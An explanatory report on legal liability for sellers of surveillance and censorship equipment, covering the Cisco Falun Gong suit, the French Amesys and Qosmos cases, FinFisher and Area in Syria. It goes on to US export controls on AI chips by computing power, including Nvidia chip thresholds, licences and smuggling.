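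## Lawsuits and prosecutions against sellers of surveillance and censorship equipment

Holding sellers liable after a sale is a third way to attach consequences to how a product is used, alongside licence requirements and blacklists. A court hearing a case years later can examine what the customer did with the product, whereas a licensing officer has to predict it. The court therefore has better evidence, but the harm has already happened by the time it rules.

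Suppose the police use the surveillance module from the earlier example to identify a reader of an opposition news channel, then arrest and torture him. He could sue the company that wrote the module. A prosecutor could charge the company's managers as accomplices to torture, or with exporting the module without a licence. The torture might hardly come up at a trial on the export charge.

### Falun Gong members against Cisco

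The best-known civil suit began in 2011. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999, sued the American network-equipment maker Cisco and two of its executives. They accused Cisco of helping to design and build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to find them.

The case never reached trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true. Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised that account in her dissent in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). According to the plaintiffs, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a system to gather Falun Gong members' addresses, browsing histories, finances and family details, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. In 2001 the party chose Cisco to submit designs. Cisco's engineers in the United States then created a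 system that analysed patterns in members' internet use, identified individuals and monitored their traffic in real time. Engineers in San Jose continued to support and expand it. Interrogators used information from the system, including details about relatives, to pressure detainees into renouncing their beliefs.

Cisco has denied the accusations since the suit began. It says it sold China the same equipment it sells elsewhere, and that it never customised its products to help a government censor the internet or track people.

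If Cisco sold only ordinary routers and switches, it was in much the same position as the maker of a traffic-management box. But any Cisco engineers who wrote software to recognise members of a banned religion would almost certainly have known its purpose. The plaintiffs cited brochures from Chinese trade shows that advertised Cisco's services as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong. Anderson wanted export officials to use such marketing as evidence of what a product was designed for.

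A federal judge dismissed the suit against Cisco in 2014, partly because even a customised version of China's Golden Shield could serve ordinary crime control. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals revived it and held that victims could sue for aiding and abetting. Judge Morgan Christen dissented in part, because a ruling against Cisco would require an American court to find that the Chinese Communist Party and a Chinese ministry had violated international law.

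### The Supreme Court's decision

The plaintiffs relied on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over civil wrongs that violate international law, but it does not list those wrongs. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court left judges a narrow power to recognise new ones. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets a victim sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. One plaintiff, an American citizen, sued the two executives under it.

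On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco under both laws. It held 6–3 that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 statute over violations of international law, and 8–1 that the 1991 act does not cover people who aid and abet torture. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the result of the second ruling but not with all of the majority's reasoning.

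Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, argued that suits under the 1789 statute inevitably affect foreign policy, since even a case against an American company usually requires judges to examine what a foreign government did. She also argued that the power to create rights to sue belongs to Congress. The Court had already decided in other areas of law that judges should not create such rights if there is even one sound reason to leave the matter to Congress. Barrett concluded that cases under the 1789 statute would always present such a reason. Because the plaintiffs had no right to sue over the abuses, they could not sue Cisco for helping with them.

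Her reading of the 1991 act was simpler. She noted that the act never mentions aiding and abetting, and she read "subject" people to torture as meaning to cause them to undergo it, whereas an accomplice may be several steps away from the torturer.

Sotomayor answered that Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, so a private suit over it would hardly change relations with China. China had objected to an earlier suit against its officials but had filed nothing in this one. She also accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it, and of failing to explain why courts could still hear suits over piracy but not over genocide. She cited a study that found only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 had succeeded.

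Sotomayor dissented alone on the 1991 act. In her view, informants "subject" a victim to torture if they pass on sensitive information that lets the torturer exploit the victim's weaknesses. The plaintiffs made a very similar allegation, that interrogators had used the Golden Shield's records about their families.

Sotomayor's reply on foreign policy is persuasive for this suit, but Barrett's argument about Congress does not depend on the facts of the case, including what the defendant sold. The ruling therefore protects a company that built a tool to hunt down members of a religious minority as fully as one that sold a standard router.

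The decision also leaves open whether an accomplice must intend to help the abuse or only know about it, which matters to sellers everywhere. Cisco had raised that question, but the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide only the two questions about the right to sue, according to its order granting review, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026).

### What remains possible in the United States

Davis Polk, which represented Cisco, wrote in *Complete Supreme Court victory for Cisco in landmark Alien Tort Statute case* (2026) that the decision effectively ends the litigation. Other victims of surveillance have few federal laws left to sue under. The majority did not disturb suits over three offences recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violations of safe conduct and infringements of ambassadors' rights. These do not help people whom the police found through their email. Under the Torture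 Victim Protection Act of 1991, victims can still sue individuals who torture them or order their torture, but the act does not apply to companies, and equipment sellers do not normally give such orders.

State-law claims such as wrongful death do not depend on either statute, though plaintiffs would probably have to argue over time limits and which country's law applies. Federal hacking law lets some computer owners sue intruders, and WhatsApp used it to win a jury verdict against the spyware maker NSO Group in 2025. That law is poorly suited to cases about deep packet inspection (DPI), because the operator usually owns the network and has agreed to the equipment.

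Unless Congress creates a new right to sue, the American response to harmful sales will depend mainly on officials who refuse licences, impose penalties or blacklist companies. People harmed by a sale that officials allowed will find it very hard to win damages from the seller.

### The French complicity cases

In France, rights groups have tried to get sellers prosecuted as accomplices. In October 2011 the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and the French Human Rights League filed a criminal complaint accusing Amesys, the maker of the EAGLE surveillance system, of complicity in torture in Libya under Muammar Gaddafi.

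The Paris prosecutor's office decided in March 2012 that there were insufficient grounds for an investigation into Amesys, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. An investigating judge opened one in May anyway, and an appeal court let it continue in January 2013. The judge could do this because French law lets victims and rights groups bring a criminal complaint before a judge as civil parties. Five Libyan victims joined the case.

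Judges did not charge any individuals until June 2021. They then charged Amesys's former chief executive with complicity in torture over the sale to Libya, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*. They also charged three current and former executives of a successor company, Nexa Technologies, with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances over a sale to Egypt. The Centre's *Surveillance & torture in Egypt & Libya* dates the two sales to 2007 and 2014 and reports that the judges extended their inquiry to sales to Saudi Arabia. By late November 2021, Nexa itself faced charges.

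Charges at this stage are provisional. The investigating judge needs serious or consistent evidence to bring them and decides only later whether to send the case to trial. In November 2022 the Paris appeal court upheld the charges against Amesys and its executives over Libya but cancelled those against two employees, according to FIDH's *France* (2022). Neither the Libyan nor the Egyptian case appears to have reached trial by late 2026, 15 years after the complaint against Amesys.

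To convict someone of complicity under the French penal code, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly helped others prepare or commit a crime. France's highest criminal court applied this rule in September 2021 in a case about the cement company Lafarge, which had paid armed groups in Syria to keep a factory running. The court held that accomplices to crimes against humanity must know that others are committing or will commit such crimes, but need not share their aims. A company that knowingly helps a government torture people can therefore be guilty even if its only motive is profit.

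Prosecutors in the Libya case therefore do not have to show that anyone at Amesys wanted Gaddafi's opponents to suffer, but they probably need more than Libya's general reputation to prove that the managers knew about the torture. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit re Libya*, Amesys replied that it signed the contract during a diplomatic rapprochement, when Libya said it wanted to fight terrorism. It also said that its equipment could not monitor telephone lines and that it had complied with French, European and international law.

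Proving that surveillance equipment contributed to an abuse requires evidence from inside the customer's operation, because the police might have found the victim through an informer or a seized phone instead. If an interrogator confronted a detainee with emails that only the surveillance system could have collected, that would show the system was used against the detainee, but usually only the detainee or a former official can testify to it.

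In July 2012, FIDH and the Human Rights League filed a complaint against Qosmos, whose traffic-classification devices were to feed the monitoring centre that Area was building in Syria. Qosmos denied wrongdoing and filed its own complaint for malicious accusation in September, listed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qosmos investigation re Syria*. Judges opened an investigation in 2014 and made Qosmos an "assisted witness" (a status between witness and suspect) the next year, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French judge says technology firm Qosmos now assisted witness* (2015) reports. The judiciary cleared Qosmos in December 2020, according to IrpiMedia's *Surveillance tech and export licenses* (2023).

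A component maker is harder to convict than the company that assembles the whole system. Qosmos's devices only collected and classified traffic, so prosecutors would have had to link that step, through Utimaco's storage and Area's analysis software, to a particular arrest. Area also insisted that the system had never operated. If so, it could not have helped anyone commit torture, whatever Qosmos knew about the customer.

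### FinFisher and the missing licence

In May 2023, German prosecutors charged four managers of the FinFisher group with selling FinSpy spyware to Turkey's intelligence services without an export licence, according to DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023). FinSpy, made by the group's Munich companies, takes over a phone and gives the operator access to its calls, messages, files and location. Prosecutors did not need to prove what the customer did with the software to bring the charge.

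FinSpy appeared in the summer of 2017 on a Turkish website that imitated an opposition campaign. Visitors who thought they were downloading an app for protesters would install the spyware. GFF's *Illegal Spyware Exports*, an account by a German civil-rights group that helped to bring the complaint, sets out the evidence for an unlicensed export:

- Since 2015, companies had needed a licence to export such software outside the EU.
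- Technical analysis showed that the sample from Turkey was a version produced after the requirement began.
- The German government told parliament in June 2019 that it had issued no licence for software of this kind since then.

Together these facts made a strong case, even without Turkish police files or testimony from a victim, that someone had exported the software illegally. The complainants still needed further evidence of who had exported it, because it could have reached Turkey through an affiliate or a reseller.

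GFF, its three partner organisations and the technical analysts whose work they used had done much of the investigating before the complaint reached Munich prosecutors in July 2019. Investigators searched offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020, according to ECCHR, a Berlin legal organisation and one of the partners. Prosecutors later announced that they had seized the companies' accounts.

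The prosecutors say the managers never applied for a licence and tried to avoid detection, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023). They also allege that someone falsified export documents to hide the destination, as Duane Morris' *Germany* (2023) reports. The prosecutors worked with authorities in five other countries. FinFisher denied supplying Turkey or breaking export rules. The penalty could be a fine or up to five years in prison, according to ECCHR's *German prosecutor opens criminal investiation into FinFisher for selling spyware to Turkey* (2019).

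There appears to have been no verdict by late 2026. The investigation still led the companies to file for insolvency in early 2022 and stop trading. IrpiMedia reports that the insolvency also ended the freeze on their assets, so the state may recover little of the money even if it wins.

### One Syrian project in four countries

The Italian company Area was combining French, German and American products in the monitoring centre it was building in Syria, so the project came under several legal systems, with very different results.

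| Country | Company and legal issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Area, export rules | Case dropped in 2018 |
| France | Qosmos, complicity in torture | Cleared in 2020 |
| Germany | Utimaco | No investigation, according to IrpiMedia |
| United States | Area, unlicensed transfer of American goods | $100,000 settlement |

In late 2012, Italian prosecutors accused Area of financing terrorism. They lacked clear evidence and reduced the case to a breach of export rules. After five years, the prosecutor asked a judge to close it, noting that surveillance systems for internet networks had been added to the list of dual-use products only on 1 January 2015, and Area had exported its equipment in 2011.

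FinFisher's alleged exports took place in 2016 and 2017, after the EU had added internet surveillance systems and intrusion software to its control list. Area's came before the list covered its system, which made the Italian case very hard to win, even though the system was much closer to a purpose-built surveillance tool than an ordinary traffic manager is.

As another defence, Area's founder, Andrea Formenti, told the prosecutor that the company had asked the economic development ministry for authorisation. According to IrpiMedia, a government official later confirmed to the Senate that the ministry had granted it. Even if the list had covered the equipment, prosecutors would have struggled to punish Area for a sale the government had approved.

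The American case was easier because it relied on the near-total licence requirement for Syria, which BIS had also used against the Dubai distributor of Blue Coat's devices. Officials did not have to decide whether the equipment was a surveillance system or what Syria would do with it. But the $100,000 penalty was small for a company that could win a national monitoring contract, and Formenti said it came with no further restrictions on the business.

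### What prosecutors must prove

The cases only partly support the claim, often made by supporters of item-based controls, that these controls are easier to enforce than end-use controls. The table compares what each kind of prosecution requires.

| Offence | The product | The seller's knowledge | The customer's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting a listed item without a licence | Matched a list entry on the export date | For a deliberate offence, the seller meant to export it without a licence | No proof needed |
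| Sending goods to an embargoed country without a licence | Fell under the embargo | Little or none for an American civil penalty | No proof needed |
| Breaching the EU's human-rights catch-all | Was an unlisted cyber-surveillance item | The seller was aware of the intended abuse, or in some countries suspected it | The customer intended the abuse |
| Complicity in torture | Helped the torturers, whether or not it was on a list | The seller knew that they were committing or would commit torture | The torture took place |

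A missing licence for a listed item is easier to prove than complicity because most of the evidence is in the exporter's own country. Investigators can examine the product, the company's emails and the licensing records without help from the government that bought the product. Charges in the FinFisher licensing case came less than four years after the complaint, while the Amesys complicity investigation took almost ten years to reach the same stage. One case from each country is not enough to measure how much the type of charge affects the time taken, since French and German prosecutors also differ in their procedures and resources.

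Classification was relatively simple in the FinFisher case because few people would mistake FinSpy for an ordinary business product. A case about deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment could become a dispute between expert witnesses over whether the product meets the six conditions for internet surveillance systems, and a manufacturer of traffic-management boxes would probably win. The advantage of a control list therefore depends on how specialised the product is, and network equipment is often general-purpose.

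Prosecution also depends on someone discovering the sale. A sample of FinSpy was on a public website because the software had to reach its targets' phones, but a monitoring device can sit in an exchange building for years without giving outsiders anything to analyse. Even a clear list of controlled items is of little use if investigators cannot establish which company shipped the product. GFF says that makers of surveillance software have used complicated international company structures to get around export rules, which makes prosecution harder.

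In catch-all cases, prosecutors must classify the product and then prove what the exporter knew about the customer's plans. Unlike in complicity cases, they do not have to wait for the abuse to happen. But no prosecution under the European human-rights clause appears to have become public, so there is no record of how courts would weigh a customer's vague remark or a salesperson's failure to ask about it.

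### Whether sellers could have known

Sellers argue that it is unfair to judge them by what a customer did years later. Area S.p.A. (2011) made this case in a statement during the Syrian crackdown. The company said it had won an open international tender in 2009, well before the unrest, to supply a system with the standard features of lawful interception. It also said that the components were widely available, that it had filed the contract with the Italian authorities, and that it had never dealt with Syria's intelligence services or armed forces.

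The diplomatic background makes this argument more persuasive. Area signed the contract in March 2010, the day before Italy's president arrived in Damascus to strengthen relations. Amesys made a similar point about Libya. A company can reasonably argue that it had no more cause for suspicion than its own foreign ministry if its government was encouraging trade with the country.

Rights groups can reply that the warning signs were already public. In July 2010, after Area had signed but before it shipped anything, Human Rights Watch described how Syrian authorities were prosecuting bloggers and dissidents. That should have led a careful seller to ask questions, but by itself it would probably not prove that the seller knew its system would contribute to torture.

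Work for a particular customer is stronger evidence of what a seller knew. To customise a system, engineers have to learn what the customer wants to find. They meet the people who will run it during training, and under long support contracts they learn when the customer's work changes. The Falun Gong plaintiffs relied heavily on allegations of such customisation and support, which Cisco denied, saying it had sold standard products. The complaint against Amesys likewise alleges that the company helped the Libyan authorities develop and monitor their network.

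Nearly every large network installation needs some customisation, so the kind of customisation matters. A filter that sorts people by religion is strong evidence of repression, unlike menus translated into Arabic or a connection to the local billing system. In the Italian investigation, some former Area employees described a man called Firas who they believed had ties to the Syrian secret services. Prosecutors never identified him and confirmed his role, which would have allowed them to challenge Area's claim that it had no contact with intelligence agencies.

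Support also changes the date for judging what a seller could have foreseen. Area's exports ran from February to November 2011, and mass protests in Syria began that March. Area could argue that nobody could have foreseen the crackdown when it signed the contract, and perhaps when it made the first shipments, but not when it made the later ones. In its November statement, Area said that it had suspended all work more than two months earlier, and that without a change in the law it had to consider its contractual obligations before deciding what to do. The EU changed the law in January 2012 with an embargo that also covered existing contracts.

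When liability depends on what a seller knew, a seller that trains the customer's staff and visits every few months takes a greater legal risk than one that ships the equipment and has no further contact, because it learns more about the customer. Some companies may therefore offer less support or keep their engineers away from sensitive questions. Rules that treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge reduce this incentive, but prosecutors still have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

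After his company's five years under investigation, Formenti told IrpiMedia that he wanted a carefully classified list that could adapt quickly to new technology and political changes, and clearer European guidance on acceptable customers. He also wanted independent inspectors, whom he compared to election observers, to check that buyers complied with their licences. Such inspectors could find misuse that a seller has little reason to look for, but a security service would have to let them in.

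Even with such inspectors, these laws would not cover some sales of equipment that only blocks communication. The Falun Gong plaintiffs sued over abuses such as torture, forced labour and arbitrary detention, and the French charges concern torture and disappearances. An engineer who knowingly helps a ministry silence the opposition by blocking a messaging service has probably committed no offence under the laws that prosecutors used in these cases, provided the equipment is unlisted, the country is under no embargo and nobody is tortured or detained as a result.

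## Export controls on AI chips by computing power

Technical limits work poorly for deep packet inspection (DPI), because no technical specification distinguishes a censor's equipment from a phone company's. They work better for AI chips, although these are just as general-purpose. AI chips do many simple calculations in parallel, and the same chip can train a chatbot, a program that finds tumours or one that helps to design missiles. Since October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It cited weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human-rights abuses as its reasons (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

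### The first limits and the chips that avoided them

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits, one on how fast it calculates and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the second limit as 600 gigabytes per second. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that must keep swapping results, so a slow connection leaves them idle. The rule applied only to China, and officials reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial.

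Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, sold a chip called the A100 that exchanged data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with the connection slowed to 400. It later slowed the connection on a faster chip, the H100, to make the H800. Both redesigned chips did AI calculations as fast as the originals. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year. Engineers can partly make up for a slow connection by writing software that sends less data between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

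BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Hughes Hubbard's *Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing Chips* explains that BIS dropped the limit on connection speed, so slowing the connection no longer exempted a chip from the controls. BIS's reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

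### How to calculate the two measures

The 2023 rule relies on two numbers. One is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work with several lengths, the highest result counts. Multiplying by bit length puts operations on longer and shorter numbers on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

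According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it does 624 trillion, which gives the same result.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.04.

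According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' notes, the control's upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A100 narrowly meets both criteria. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exception lets companies sell some of these lower-tier chips after notifying BIS.

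The density test stops buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Suppose Nvidia cut the A100 design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would need a licence. Cutting the design into four would avoid the control, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,248. But the buyer would then need four times as many chips and extra wiring between them.

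The table applies the limits to four Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications and published die sizes.

| Chip | Connection speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

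Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit. A chip with that TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon to also stay under the density limit of 3.2, and the H20 has 814. The density test did not prevent avoidance, but it made avoidance more costly because Nvidia had to use a very large and expensive piece of silicon for modest performance.

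### Why a limit suits chips better than network equipment

A chip's peak rate depends on circuits that its maker fixes at the factory, so a software download cannot double an A100's rate the way a new rule can turn a traffic manager into a censorship device. Makers can, however, sell a chip with some features switched off, and the 2022 export rule therefore also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the restricted connection speed.

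A chip's computing power also tracks the capability that worries officials. Training a given model takes a roughly fixed number of operations, so a company whose chips are half as fast needs twice as many of them or twice as long. By contrast, a ministry can block a messaging service with very little equipment.

TPP can also be added up across chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan that gave many countries a quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates this with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each, almost exactly the figure for an H200. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan. A quota of this kind would make little sense for DPI equipment, because censorship does not increase in proportion to the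 number of boxes a country has.

Outsiders can check a chip's performance in a laboratory or its design at the foundry, the factory that makes chips for other companies. BIS requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip exceeds the limits and is meant for data centres unless acceptable evidence shows otherwise. A designer therefore cannot escape the control simply by understating what its chip can do. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption for chips from designers it has not approved or authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

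Some ordinary products come close to the limits. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the 2023 rule excludes certain high-end gaming chips. This exclusion depends partly on whether a company designed or marketed the chip for data centres, and a vendor can shape that evidence through its marketing materials. However the vendor markets it, a gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more still falls under the control, although Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists it as eligible for the exception with notification. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,300.

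### What the limits leave out

TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch data from memory, and this is often the bottleneck when a trained model generates text. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes per second to and from its memory, more than the original H100, although it has only 15% of that chip's TPP. It therefore ran models well but was weak for training them. In December 2024 BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to BIS, every stack of this memory then in production exceeded the new limit. The control made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but it did not restrict the H20, because its memory was already built in.

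Even a more precise measure of chip performance would not show what a customer is doing with the chips. Suppose three organisations in Shanghai each order 500 H200s. A hospital wants to train a model that finds tumours on scans, a contractor is building a system that tracks people across police cameras, and a research institute is working on warheads. The orders look the same, and so does most of the arithmetic the chips would perform. The performance limit requires a licence for all three but does not help officials tell them apart.

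The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China seeks to use advanced chips, and the AI models they train, to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. On that view, the total computing power in China matters because the government could redirect it, so BIS accepts that the hospital will lose its order. This broad aim is a large part of why an item-based control suits AI chips. Someone who thinks the United States should restrict only particular abuses, such as work on warheads, will see many of the refused sales, including the hospital's, as overcontrol.

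The limits are less suited to preventing repression. BIS's concerns included surveillance and, according to the accounting firm KPMG, extended to the surveillance of persecuted ethnic minorities. But facial recognition needs far less computing power than a leading chatbot, so a police force could probably run it on chips below the limits.

### Rules on uses and users

BIS's 2022 rule also required a licence for many chips within the limits if the seller knew that they would go into a supercomputer in China. Legally, a supercomputer is a system that can do 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). The H20 doesn't exceed the chip limits, but about 4,500 of them in that space would qualify as a supercomputer, going by the chip's published 32-bit rate of 44 trillion operations per second.

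BakerHostetler's *Expanded Export Controls on Doing Business With China* describes how this rule operates alongside older restrictions on particular customers, including the Entity List and a list of military end users. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List in October 2023. Foundries then needed a licence to send the designers the chips those companies had designed. A limit on exported chips could not have imposed this requirement, because the designers wanted their own chips.

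Under the 2023 rule, sellers also need a licence to supply restricted chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a data centre in another country. This became less clear when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved part of the requirement to another section of the regulations. A year later exporters were still asking whether the requirement applied, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that it did. Although the technical limit was clear, the system as a whole was not predictable, because sellers also had to know which customers it covered.

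In May 2025 BIS turned to what customers train. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that a company may need a licence if it knows that an AI model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It describes three situations that involve training models for companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo:

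- A company exports chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will train models for such a customer.
- A provider that already has the chips transfers them to someone who will use them for that training.
- An American gives support or does work that may assist the training.

The second situation covers a change of use after delivery, which the European clause on surveillance equipment does not. But the statement depends on the seller's knowledge, and a cloud provider may not know what a customer's model is for. For example, a developer can train a general model to write essays and later adapt it to analyse satellite images for an army. The statement also does not mention domestic repression, so if a seller knew that a customer was training a model to track dissidents, any restriction would have to come from a different rule.

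BIS published advice on warning signs at the same time. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, sellers should check whether a data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, enough for roughly 7,000 H100s, and if so, look at it more closely. Focusing on large data centres is sensible because a small one cannot train a very large model quickly, but most large data centres have nothing to do with weapons.

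BIS needed both kinds of rule because each uses information that the other doesn't. If it controlled only uses, the three buyers in Shanghai could all claim to be hospitals, and an American salesperson could probably not disprove it. If it controlled only chips above a computing-power limit, an army could build a supercomputer from thousands of chips just below the limit, or buy better ones through a subsidiary in Singapore.

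### Licences for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that officials were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The chip had not changed and was still below the published limits, so a company relying on those limits could not have foreseen the decision. That summer the administration reversed course and agreed to grant licences, and President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

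The much more powerful H200 followed. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, meets both conditions. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026, and it attaches conditions that have little to do with the chip's design:

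- Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but the licensing decision depends heavily on promises about the buyer. The item limit therefore mainly determines which sales officials review. They must then judge the customer, much as they would under an end-use control.

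The US government also collected a 25% tariff on H200 chips bound for China, which travelled from Taiwan through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them to China.

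### The evidence on smuggling

Limits on chip sales do not stop people from smuggling chips across borders. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). This was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

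The senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and in Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). These are separate problems. For example, a Chinese developer can rent time on a chip in Malaysia without moving the chip. BIS began to restrict large rentals of this kind only in November 2026.

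Huang's statement is good evidence that smuggling happens, since it was against his company's interest, but it doesn't show the scale. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known. Court cases give firmer but smaller figures. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The network's workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

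The case shows one advantage of the item-based control. Prosecutors had to establish what the goods were and where they were going, but not what anyone in China planned to do with them. The case also shows the main weakness that chips share with Blue Coat's web filters, which is that middlemen can divert them. The filters reached Syria through a distributor who lied about the customer. A performance limit cannot help once a middleman has a chip, because the chip performs the same wherever it goes.

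BIS has responded by controlling more destinations. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for restricted chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. This should make it harder to smuggle chips through those countries, but it also means paperwork for many honest buyers. Smugglers may move to countries the rule does not cover.

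A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. A computer at a known location can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply, since no signal travels faster than light. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track its processors.

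The Senate added a second bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, to its version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott endorsed the chip bills on the day of Huang's testimony. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add them to the final defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed that bill by early December.

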